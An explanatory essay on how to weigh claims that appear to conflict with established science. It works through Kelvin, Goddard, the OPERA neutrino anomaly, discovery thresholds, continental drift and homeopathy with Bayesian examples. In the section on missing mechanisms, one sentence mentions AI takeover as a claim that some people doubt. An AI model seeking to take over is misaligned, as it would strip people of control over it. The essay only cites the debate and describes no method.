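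Kelvin got the age of the Earth wrong because he assumed that the rock inside it does not flow, as England, Molnar and Richter show in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007). Most people who know the story instead blame his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Ord and colleagues do too, and use the case as an example of a failure of theory. Radioactive decay does supply about half the heat that now leaves the planet, but it takes place throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In a rigid Earth, heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so would reach the surface in 100 million years. That layer is about 5% of the mantle's volume, so including radioactivity would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer.

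We can apply the formula with invented numbers. Let H be the claim that the Earth is more than a billion years old. A Victorian reader could have been 99.9999% sure that energy is conserved but only 80% sure that the Earth's interior does not flow. If H had a probability of one half given that the interior does flow, the reader's credence in H should have been about 10%. To go much lower, the reader would have had to treat the assumption about the interior as if it were as secure as the conservation of energy.

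Kelvin's second argument was about the Sun. He could think of no adequate source for its heat except the gravitational energy released when it formed, which would last at most 100 million years. The agreement with his figure for the Earth must have increased his confidence. He ended his reply to Perry by quoting the American geologist Clarence King, who wrote that this agreement put the burden of proof on those who believed in a vast age. Ord and colleagues also recommend looking for a second, independent argument, which is normally good advice. Here the agreement was a coincidence, and both arguments were wrong for different reasons. The Earth's interior flows, and the Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion, a source Kelvin had assumed did not exist.

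This doesn't show that the geologists' instincts were better than physics. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history had certainly run through one billion years, and he agreed when Kelvin suggested ten billion, which is more than twice the age of the planet. Later geologists deferred to the physicists. According to *Geological Time*, a newspaper report of an article in *Nature*, Archibald Geikie said that geologists had been disposed to accept Kelvin's 100 million years, but that physicists had kept cutting the figure. Perry did better than either side by accepting the conservation of energy and questioning the assumptions Kelvin had added to it.

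### Rockets in a vacuum

Sometimes a claim seems to conflict with a theory only because somebody has applied the theory wrongly. In January 1920 newspapers were discussing the American physicist Robert Goddard's idea that a rocket could fly into space. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* quotes a *New York Times* editorial, "A Severe Strain on Credulity", whose writer said that Goddard did not understand action and reaction or "the need to have something better than a vacuum against which to react".

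The writer had picked the right law, Newton's third, which states that if one body pushes on another, the other pushes back equally hard. But the rocket pushes on its own exhaust gas, not on the surrounding air. Suppose a 100-kilogram rocket at rest in empty space throws 1 kilogram of gas backwards at 2,000 metres per second. The remaining 99 kilograms then move forwards at about 20 metres per second, so that the two momenta cancel. The calculation doesn't involve air, which in practice only slows the rocket down.

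The editorial writer had in effect set P(H|T) at zero when it was close to 1, so confidence in Newton should have made the writer more confident in the rocket. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 launched, as Gizmodo recounts. *Something Better than a Vacuum Against Which to React*, a blog post, quotes the correction's conclusion that further investigation and experimentation had confirmed Newton's findings. A physics student could already have found the mistake in 1920 with the law that the editorial cited.

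### Checking an alleged conflict

Anyone who hears that a claim contradicts established science can ask for four things:

1. **The law.** Which law does the claim violate, and how well have people confirmed it? "Physics" or "Natural Philosophy" is too vague, because it can cover a secure principle and a guess at the same time.
2. **The derivation.** How does the law imply that the claim is false? It helps to write out the steps and have somebody else repeat them. A long derivation leaves more room for error. With 30 steps and one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%.
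3. **The auxiliary assumptions.** What does the derivation need besides the law? Each assumption should get its own credence. Those of the form "there is nothing else that matters", such as Kelvin's assumption that there was no unknown source of energy, are especially hard to check.
4. **The tested range.** Have people tested the law and the assumptions at the speeds, sizes, temperatures and durations that the claim involves?

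A claim to have built a perpetual motion machine warrants low credence because it conflicts with the conservation of energy. Engineers have tested that law on ordinary machines of the same size and speed, and it takes only one step to derive from it that the machine can't work. The derivation mainly assumes that the machine has no hidden energy supply, which an examiner can check by measuring what goes in.

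## How scientists weigh an anomalous result against physical law

Sometimes a claim that conflicts with a well-confirmed law comes from careful experimenters who accept the law themselves. In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with anything, had apparently travelled faster than light. According to relativity, nothing can carry a signal faster than light. Most physicists thought the measurement was wrong, although for months nobody could find the mistake.

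### An early arrival

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target 730 kilometres from the detector. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, or 18 metres ahead. According to CERN's press release *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011, later updated), the physicists knew the distance to within 20 centimetres and the flight time to within 10 nanoseconds.

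Physicists express the strength of an anomalous result in standard deviations, or sigma, which measure how far it lies from the expected value compared with the usual scatter of measurements. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, puts OPERA's result at a nominal six sigma. If the experimenters had estimated all their uncertainties correctly, chance would produce a deviation this large in that direction about once in a billion tries.

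Critics at first suspected the statistics. Each pulse of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, far longer than the 60 nanoseconds in dispute, and nobody could tell which proton in a pulse had produced a particular neutrino. The physicists had compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos and found the time shift that made the two match best. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so that OPERA could match each neutrino to its pulse. The detector caught about 20 neutrinos from these pulses, and they also arrived early.

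A badly connected optical fibre made the neutrinos look early. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected by the collaboration) explains that the fibre carried a time signal 8.3 kilometres from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock. Because of the bad connection, less light reached the clock, its circuit took longer to register each signal, and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had partly offset this error. After correcting for both, the collaboration found the neutrinos 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, which is consistent with the speed of light.

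Cosmic rays showed when the fault began. Some of the particles they produce travel almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. The fibre had therefore been loose during all the measurements, including the repeat with short pulses.

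### Evidence from elsewhere

Physicists had good reason to doubt OPERA's result before anyone found the loose cable. In 1987, detectors had picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 160,000 light years away, and physicists had calculated that their speed differed from that of light by less than two parts in a billion. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million, a difference more than ten thousand times larger. At that speed, the supernova's neutrinos would have reached the Earth about four years before its light, but they arrived within hours of it.

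This did not quite rule out OPERA's result. OPERA's neutrinos had more than a thousand times as much energy as those from the supernova, and relativity might have failed only at high energies. But earlier experiments with even more energetic neutrinos had found no large excess either. Amelino-Camelia concluded that anyone who trusted OPERA would need "some rather fine-tuned new law for the speed of particles". Another experiment, MINOS, had earlier measured an excess compatible with OPERA's, but it was less than two sigma from zero.

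A more direct objection came from Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. They calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would keep emitting pairs of electrons and positrons, and would lose about three-quarters of their energy each time. The rate of loss grows as the sixth power of the energy, so energetic neutrinos lose energy much faster than the others. In their approximation, a neutrino that starts with energy E₀ arrives with energy E, where

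1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

For OPERA's speed and distance, E_T is about 12.5 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of particle energy). A neutrino that started with 50 GeV would arrive with about 12.5 GeV, and one that started with 17.5 GeV, the average for the beam, would arrive with about 12.1 GeV. But OPERA detected neutrinos with more than 12.5 GeV. Cohen and Glashow said they had refuted the claim.

The refutation also relied on an auxiliary assumption. Amelino-Camelia points out that it applies only to theories with a preferred frame of reference, a special state of rest like the one nineteenth-century physicists ascribed to the ether. A theory without such a frame could allow faster-than-light neutrinos if it also changed the law of conservation of momentum. Theorists tried this and other ways around the argument, but they had severe difficulty matching OPERA's speed without contradicting other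 data, and every candidate successor to relativity looked contrived.

### Ten thousand to one

Amelino-Camelia recalls that physicists put the odds against OPERA's result at about ten thousand to one. He attributes a factor of a thousand to experience, because he reckons that only about one in a thousand truly shocking experimental results holds up. The remaining factor of ten came mainly from the indirect bounds, such as the calculation about electron pairs. Oddly, he calls the contribution of experience "tangible but small", when it supplies three of the four factors of ten. His one-in-a-thousand figure is an impression, and a historian who counted such results might get a very different figure.

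Despite such odds, physicists wrote more than 200 papers about the result in six months. Amelino-Camelia explains that many of them preferred a one-in-ten-thousand chance of contributing to a major discovery over the certainty of doing sound but marginal work.

We can reproduce the odds with a model in which the result comes from a chance fluctuation, an unnoticed error or new physics. Suppose new physics of this kind has a prior probability of one in a million, and one experiment in a hundred contains an unnoticed error that would produce such a result. For simplicity, suppose also that either one would be certain to produce the result.

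| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.99 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| Unnoticed error | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| New physics | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

The result practically rules out chance and raises the credence in new physics a hundredfold. But error is still ten thousand times more probable than new physics, because the result was equally likely under both. The model also fits Amelino-Camelia's breakdown. If the odds against a typical shocking claim should be a thousand to one and the error rate is 1%, the claim's prior probability must be about one in 100,000. The indirect bounds then reduce OPERA's prior to one in a million.

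A more significant result would hardly have helped. At three sigma, new physics would already have had a credence of about 0.009%, and at six sigma it has 0.01%. Going to ten sigma would make the first row of the table even smaller and leave the other two as they are. If ε is the probability of an unnoticed error that would produce the result, then

P(result | new physics) / P(result | no new physics) ≤ 1/ε

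With an error rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, no matter how many neutrinos the detector records. A claim with a prior probability of one in a million needs a ratio of about a million to reach even odds.

More data from the same apparatus can still help experimenters find a mistake. Adam and colleagues compared neutrinos that arrived by day with those that arrived at night, and those that arrived in summer with those that arrived in spring and autumn, and found no significant differences. Such comparisons can reveal a fault that depends on temperature, for example, but not a cable that is equally loose all year.

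A second experiment with its own equipment is much more useful. If it too had a 1% chance of an error that produced the same early arrival, and the errors were independent, the chance of both making such an error would be one in 10,000. Two matching results would then leave the odds at about 100 to 1 against new physics, three would make them even, and four would favour new physics by 100 to 1. OPERA's repeat with short pulses helped much less, because it used the same clock and cable. If errors in handling the long pulses made up half of the 1%, ruling them out would have improved the odds only from 10,000 to 1 against to 5,000 to 1 against.

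In March 2012 an independent check came from ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system. It had recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses, all travelling at a speed consistent with that of light. CERN reported that by June four experiments at Gran Sasso agreed, including OPERA with its fault repaired. The seven ICARUS neutrinos were more informative than OPERA's original 15,000 because they were timed independently.

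The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed the same problem in his textbook *Probability Theory*, using telepathy experiments in which a person guesses hidden cards correctly too often for luck to explain. Jaynes still would not believe in telepathy, because he had considered other explanations, such as a careless experimenter or a trick, unlikely but not as unlikely as telepathy. Once the data rule out luck, these neglected explanations become much more probable. In the model above, the probability of unnoticed error likewise rises from 1% to nearly 100%. A reader who thought fraud and error even less likely than telepathy would reach the opposite conclusion from the same data, so such disputes often depend on how far people trust the experimenters.

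The model oversimplifies by treating new physics as the only alternative to chance and error. Amelino-Camelia describes another possibility, that a known quantum effect might make particles seem to arrive early without carrying any signal faster than light. Physicists have measured such effects in other experiments, but to explain the OPERA result, the effect would have had to shift each neutrino's arrival by tens of thousands of times the spread in its expected arrival time.

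### Why five sigma?

Particle physicists conventionally announce a discovery only at five sigma. Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, gives the corresponding p-value as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as discrepant as those observed if there is nothing new to find. Cowan stresses that it is not the probability that there is nothing new to find, which also depends on a prior probability.

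The five-sigma convention comes from a time when physicists looked for new particles by searching graphs for bumps. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would produce over a hundred bumps a year at three sigma and about three a year at four sigma, but only about one every 35 years at five sigma. One group at Berkeley had a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no new particle. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

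The more places people search, the more likely they are to find a large fluctuation somewhere. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. It did not apply to OPERA, which measured a single quantity.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, gives other reasons for a high threshold. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared when physicists collected more data. Experimenters also find it hard to estimate systematic uncertainties, which come from the apparatus or the analysis and do not average out. If these dominate and are twice as large as stated, a five-sigma result is only a 2.5-sigma result, which chance produces about once in 160 tries. Finally, physicists allow for how plausible the claim was beforehand, even if they never write down a prior. Lyons calls this a "subconscious Bayes' factor" and says it makes sense of the maxim that extraordinary claims require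 extraordinary evidence.

All these considerations vary between experiments, so Lyons thinks a single threshold makes little sense. He suggested a graded list to provoke discussion. Some of his entries are:

| Search | Surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic uncertainty | Suggested sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | none | none | none | 3 |
| Muon magnetism differing from theory | yes | none | yes | 4 |
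| Higgs boson | medium | from its unknown mass | medium | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | yes | very large | yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | enormous | none | yes | more than 8 |

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicted that top quarks would sometimes appear singly, so the prior was already high and three-sigma evidence was enough to accept the result. A claim that neutrinos travel faster than light needs much stronger evidence because it conflicts with relativity and because the measurement depends on a long chain of clocks and cables.

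An eight-sigma threshold offers some protection against underestimated uncertainties, since a result that met it would still be at four sigma if the true uncertainty were double the stated one. It offers much less against a fault that nobody has listed, such as the delay in OPERA's cable, which was more than seven times the timing accuracy that the physicists claimed. Lyons says that it is far better to allow for doubtful systematic uncertainties directly than to raise the threshold for everyone. He passes on a suggestion by the physicist Robert Cousins that experimenters work out how much larger their systematic uncertainties would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and then ask whether that is plausible. OPERA's six-sigma result would have fallen to five if the total uncertainty had been only 20% larger.

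Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, calls the uniform threshold a myth. He argues that it made sense for physicists hunting for bumps in their data in the 1960s, but that some physicists now apply it without much thought, even when they have already corrected for the number of places they searched. He thinks experienced physicists informally adjust for their prior belief and the consequences of being wrong.

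He also explains why a number of sigma is a poor measure of evidence. In an example from Lyons's paper, known physics predicts 1 event in an experiment and a rival theory predicts 10. The experimenters see 10, a 5.2-sigma excess, and the likelihood ratio favours the rival by about a million to one. They then start a new run ten times as long, for which known physics predicts 10 events and the rival predicts 100, and they see 31. The excess is 5.3 sigma, but the likelihood ratio now favours known physics by about 100 million to one, because 31 is even further from what the rival predicted. A count of 31 would fit neither theory, and a sensible physicist would suspect a third explanation, such as a badly estimated background.

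Grosso and colleagues propose a more modest reform, which is to apply the five-sigma threshold after correcting a result's significance for the number of places searched. Physicists can now often calculate that number. When one of the two experiments that found the Higgs boson made this correction, its result fell from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma. Physicists usually apply the threshold before the correction, which can then reduce five sigma to three or four. Grosso and colleagues aim to give every search for new physics the same safety margin. They accept a lower standard for processes that the Standard Model already predicts, and say that the distinction is ultimately Bayesian. They also warn that machine-learning programs can scan the data for anything unusual, which makes the number of places searched much larger and harder to calculate.

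### Dividing the blame

An experiment always tests a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the clocks work, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower credence in each. His example was a discrepancy between the Moon's observed motion and the motion predicted by Newton's theory on the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. He found that, given reasonable initial credences, the discrepancy could make the assumption about tides very improbable while barely lowering credence in Newton's theory.

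The same kind of calculation works for OPERA, here with invented numbers. Let T be relativity and A the assumption that the timing system works. Imagine somebody who is less sure of relativity than of the clocks, with credences of 0.9 in T and 0.95 in A, and who treats the two as independent. If both are true, the result is practically impossible. If the timing system is faulty, suppose the chance of an early arrival of this size is 0.1, whether or not relativity is true. If relativity is false but the clocks work, suppose the chance is only 0.001, because few theories that could replace relativity predict this speed at this energy and normal speeds elsewhere. The three remaining combinations then have these weights:

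- T true, A false: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045
- T false, A true: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.000095
- both false: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Dividing by their sum gives a new credence of about 0.88 in relativity and only 0.02 in the timing system. Although this person initially trusted the clocks more than relativity, their credence in the clocks falls much further, because a faulty clock would explain the result much better than the falsity of relativity would. If a well-motivated rival to relativity had predicted this early arrival, raising the 0.001 to 0.1, the credence in relativity would have dropped to about 0.31 and the credence in the clocks would have been about 0.66.

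Two more recent anomalies in particle physics show that the error behind an anomaly can lie in different places. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet. In 2021 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, confirmed an earlier measurement of its strength. The combined result was 4.2 sigma away from the accepted prediction of the Standard Model, enough for a discovery on Lyons's graded list. But the prediction included a contribution from quarks that theorists could not calculate from first principles at the time and had inferred from other experiments. New calculations on supercomputers later gave a larger contribution. By the time Fermilab published its final result in June 2025, theorists had revised the prediction, and it agreed with the measurement. The measurement had been right, and as far as anyone could tell, the Standard Model was too. The error was in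 how theorists had derived the prediction from the model, though they still had to explain why the older data had pointed to a different value.

The other anomaly concerned the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022 the CDF collaboration, also at Fermilab, reported a mass of about 80,434 megaelectronvolts, seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction. Earlier measurements had been closer to the prediction, and in 2024 the CMS collaboration at CERN measured the mass with nearly the same precision and got about 80,360, in good agreement with the prediction. If the two groups estimated their uncertainties correctly, their results differ by about five sigma, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. New physics doesn't explain it much better, because the W boson should have the same mass in both experiments. At least one of the measurements probably contains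 an error, and CMS's is more credible because it agrees with the Standard Model and the other experiments. No one had identified an error in CDF's analysis when CMS announced its result, but a person can reasonably believe that there is an error before knowing what it is.

### Crystals that broke no theorem

The same reasoning can lead people to dismiss a correct result if they overestimate how much the law covers. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, meaning it looked the same after a 36-degree turn. Sharp spots indicate an orderly arrangement of atoms, but according to textbooks, no crystal could have this symmetry.

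Crystallographers had a proof that a periodic crystal, which repeats the same unit at regular intervals in every direction, cannot have tenfold symmetry. If turning the crystal through an angle θ leaves the pattern of repeats unchanged, we can describe the turn with a table of whole numbers, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. Turns of 180, 120, 90 and 60 degrees satisfy this condition. Tenfold symmetry requires a turn of 36 degrees, for which 2 cos θ is about 1.62.

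The theorem still holds, but it applies only to periodic arrangements. Mathematicians already knew in the 1970s of patterns that are orderly without being periodic, and Shechtman's alloy, now called a quasicrystal, was an example. The alloy contradicted the belief that all orderly solids are periodic, which crystallographers had formed by generalising from the crystals they had studied, much as zoologists had generalised about mammals.

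Sceptics also had a reasonable explanation of how the result could be wrong. The chemist Linus Pauling argued that several ordinary crystals had grown together at angles and produced a misleading pattern. By 1987 other laboratories had grown samples large enough to test this with X-rays, which confirmed the symmetry. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011, shortly after OPERA's announcement. OPERA's neutrino result really did conflict with relativity, but the alloy seemed to violate a theorem only because people overlooked the theorem's first condition.

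### Precognition

Also in 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the position only after they had guessed. When the pictures were erotic, participants were right about 53% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

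The same psychologist ran all nine experiments with similar methods, so a flaw in one was likely to affect the others. They therefore can't be treated as independent repeats of the kind OPERA needed. Suppose each experiment had a one-in-five chance of producing a false positive through some flaw in method, such as flexible choices about which data to analyse. The likelihood ratio of each could then be at most 5. If the experiments were independent, nine ratios of 5 would multiply to nearly two million, enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. If they all shared one flaw, the combined ratio would still be about 5.

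The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock have argued that scientists can ignore such data. They say that precognition and other parapsychological claims cannot be true because they conflict with basic principles of physics, such as the principle that causes precede their effects. On this view, an apparently positive result only means that something went wrong, and scientists don't need to find out what.

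Etzel Cardeña, another psychologist, had defended the opposite view in a 2018 review. He argued that the evidence for several of these effects, pooled across experiments, is comparable to that for accepted findings in psychology. He also denied that physics rules them out, since some physicists question whether time really flows and quantum theory allows correlations between distant particles.

Reber and Alcock are right that the error rate limits what such experiments can show, and pooling the experiments does not remove this limit if they share flaws. Cardeña's appeal to physics does little to support his case, because a theory can allow strange correlations without predicting that students can guess a picture's position. But he is right to ask for the derivation. Reber and Alcock move from "conflicts with physics" to "cannot be true", which requires a prior of zero. They also have not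 shown that the conflict is as direct as a perpetual motion machine's conflict with the conservation of energy.

Physicists were also almost certain that OPERA's result was wrong, but they investigated it anyway. They found a loose cable and confirmed that the method for analysing long pulses worked. Bem's experiments were similarly useful because he had followed practices that many psychologists considered normal. Those who rejected his conclusion therefore had to ask what other false results those practices might have produced.

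In 2023 Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a large replication of Bem's experiment with the curtains. They designed it with both believers and sceptics, and settled the analysis in advance. More than 2,000 participants guessed correctly slightly less than 50% of the time. This is evidence against Bem's effect, though anyone who ignores parapsychological data on principle would have to ignore it too.

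## Absence of a known mechanism

Critics of precognition also object that nobody can say how it would work. Geologists raised the same objection against continental drift, and doctors raise it against homeopathy. Some people raise it against an AI takeover, although writers on AI risk have proposed mechanisms for one. Someone who says that a claim has no mechanism may mean that researchers have not found one, that accepted theory rules one out, or that a proposed mechanism has proved too weak.

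If accepted theory rules out every possible mechanism for a claim, the claim conflicts with the theory, as claims of perpetual motion do. The other two complaints are usually much weaker grounds for doubt.

### How much a failed search counts

Suppose researchers have looked for a mechanism and found none. Let p be the prior probability that some process produces the claimed effect, and let d be the probability that researchers would have identified the process by now if it exists. If it exists, the search had a probability of 1 − d of failing. If it doesn't, the search was bound to fail. By Bayes' theorem,

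P(process exists | search failed) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d. The table gives the resulting credence for several values of p and d.

| Prior p | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

With a prior of 0.3, a failed search lowers the credence to about 4% if it would very probably have found an existing mechanism, but only to about 28% if it had little chance of finding one. Similarly, failing to find a passport after emptying every drawer in a hotel room is much stronger evidence that it isn't there than failing to find one after a glance round a warehouse. To estimate d, the probability that the search would have found a mechanism if one existed, we need to know how many people have searched, for how long, and whether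 their instruments could have detected the process. If nobody has searched, d is zero and the lack of a known mechanism is not evidence against the claim.

The formula does not apply if p already takes the failed search into account.

Refuting a particular mechanism removes only that mechanism's share of the probability. A geologist might give continental drift a credence of 20%, with 5% for drift driven by the forces its first proponent suggested and 15% for drift driven by something else. If a physicist shows that the suggested forces are too weak, the 5% disappears. The new credence is 15% divided by the remaining 95%, or about 16%. The "something else" includes forces nobody has thought of yet, and a geologist who forgets these will lower their credence too far.

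### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. According to the historian Naomi Oreskes's *Continental Drift*, the edges of the continents fit together like pieces of a jigsaw, and geologists had found similar fossils and rock formations on continents that are now far apart. Drift could also explain why the climate of some places had changed so much, since a continent might have moved between climate zones.

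Many geologists had explained such facts by supposing that the Earth shrank as it cooled, so that its surface wrinkled into mountains and some of the land sank to become ocean floor. This theory had a clear mechanism, but by the early twentieth century there was strong evidence against it. The folds in the Alps and the Appalachians implied far more shrinkage than cooling could produce, and physicists had discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth. Measurements of gravity also showed that mountains float on denser material, so a continent could not simply sink. Wegener agreed that the continents had once been connected but explained their separation by sideways movement.

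He suggested two forces that might move a continent. The Earth's rotation pushes floating continents slightly towards the equator, and the tidal pull of the Moon and the Sun might drag them westwards. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued in *The Earth* (1924) that both forces were far too weak. By a rough calculation, a continent 35 kilometres thick presses on each square metre beneath it with about a billion newtons. The push towards the equator is only about a millionth of that, or 1,000 newtons per square metre, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram man. Solid rock can withstand stresses at least ten thousand times as large. Textbooks often add that tides strong enough to move a continent would stop the Earth's rotation within about a year.

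Jeffreys was right about these forces, but there might have been others. He also argued more generally that rock strong enough to hold up mountains would not give way to a small force, however long it acted. If so, drift was almost physically impossible. But this argument depended on how rock behaves over millions of years, which had also been the weak point in Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth.

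Supporters of drift pointed out that Scandinavia has been rising ever since the ice that once covered it melted, so the material underneath must be able to flow. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued, much as Perry had against Kelvin, that material that behaves as if it were rigid when earthquake waves pass through it could still yield to slow, steady stress. By about 1930 he had also proposed a stronger driving force. He thought that heat from radioactivity made the rock beneath the crust circulate, rising under mid-ocean ridges, carrying the continents along and sinking at the deep trenches. John Joly, an Irish geologist, suggested that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer below the continents, allowing even small forces to move them. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought that continents might break and slide downhill over a glassy layer.

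Continental drift won general acceptance only in the 1960s, after new evidence that it had happened. In the 1950s British geophysicists studied the magnetism of old rocks and found that the rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. At first, movement of the poles seemed more likely, but by the end of the decade comparisons between India and Australia pointed to moving continents. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and proposed that the crust moves apart at the mid-ocean ridges and descends at the trenches.

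Hess's idea led to a test. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so if new ocean floor forms at a ridge and spreads outwards, it should carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. Lawrence Morley and, independently, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews predicted this, and by 1966 data from naval surveys had confirmed it. The likelihood ratio was large because a fixed ocean floor gave no reason to expect such stripes.

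Scientists did not have to measure the driving force before accepting that continents move. In the modern theory, plate tectonics, continents travel on plates that often include ocean floor as well, rather than ploughing through the ocean floor as Wegener had imagined. Jeffreys had therefore given good reasons to reject the kind of movement Wegener imagined, which does not happen. He still had not accepted drift when he died in 1989.

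### Why did geologists reject drift?

Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected continental drift because it had no credible mechanism, according to *The shifting fortunes of drift*, a Times Higher Education review of Oreskes's book on the subject. Oreskes calls this explanation false. Geologists in several countries had seriously debated mechanisms, and many thought Holmes had found the right one.

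She attributes the fierce opposition in the United States to three other commitments. American geologists believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the observations, and they thought Wegener had started with his theory and then looked for evidence. They had also predicted gravity very successfully with a model in which the crust varies in density but not in thickness, whereas drift would have squeezed the crust into different thicknesses. Finally, they interpreted the past by analogy with the present. For example, they used fossil animals to identify ancient climate zones, and drift could have made such inferences unreliable.

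Oreskes's best evidence is that Europeans knew about the same proposed mechanisms and were more receptive. The lack of a mechanism therefore cannot by itself explain why Americans were so hostile, though it may still have kept many geologists on both continents from being convinced. Joly and Holmes relied on guesses about the Earth's interior that nobody could test at the time, and a tested mechanism would surely have persuaded more geologists.

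Historians also disagree about how good the critics' arguments were. Many think the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists justified rejecting all forms of drift. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this and denies that the symposium turned American opinion against him.

American geologists who objected about the thickness of the crust were pointing to a conflict, but with a successful model rather than a law of physics. Geologists could have given up the assumption of uniform thickness and kept the idea that continents float. The objection to Wegener's method was a reason to check whether he had used evidence selectively, but it had little bearing on whether continents move.

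A rival explanation also weakened Wegener's case. In 1933 two geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow strips of land had once connected the continents and later sunk. Animals walking across them would explain the similar fossils on both sides of an ocean, even if the continents had never moved. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for these land bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. Many geologists accepted them anyway, and it took entirely new evidence to reopen the question.

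### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

In medicine, researchers can often test whether something works long before they find out how, which is why Hill would not demand a known mechanism. In the eighteenth century, the surgeon Percivall Pott noticed that chimney sweeps were especially prone to scrotal cancer. Biologists then knew nothing that would support or refute the idea that the work caused the disease. But the association was very strong. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died of this cancer about 200 times as often as workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils.

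Hill also described about a thousand workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when about one such death would have been expected from national death rates. If the deaths were independent, the probability of at least 16 occurring by chance would be less than one in ten trillion. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one such death was expected. The excess occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes and had joined before the refinery changed its methods in 1923. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before Hill wrote, animal experiments had offered no clue. He still thought that nobody would hesitate to call this a grave industrial hazard.

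Doctors have accepted treatments without knowing how they work. Howick (2011) points out in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that people took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that researchers still do not understand general anaesthesia well. Surgeons use deep brain stimulation, which passes an electric current through part of the brain, to suppress tremors in Parkinson's disease, though they are not sure how it does so.

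The bottom row of the table shows why this is reasonable. If trials have already raised the credence that a drug works to 99%, a failed search for its mechanism lowers the credence only to about 91%, even if the search had a 90% chance of success. The starting credence for anaesthesia is much higher, because surgeons watch patients sleep through operations every day.

### Homeopathy

Defenders of homeopathy sometimes compare it to aspirin, which people used before they knew how it worked. But an aspirin tablet contains a chemical that could react with something in the body, whereas many homeopathic remedies contain no such chemical.

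Homeopaths treat an illness with a substance that causes similar symptoms in healthy people, after diluting it repeatedly. A remedy labelled 30C has been diluted 30 times, each time to one part in a hundred, for a total of one part in 10⁶⁰. Suppose the first bottle contains 342 grams of sugar, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and each later bottle holds the same volume. After 12 dilutions the expected number of sugar molecules in the bottle is 0.6. After 30 it is about 6 × 10⁻³⁷, so the bottle almost certainly contains none.

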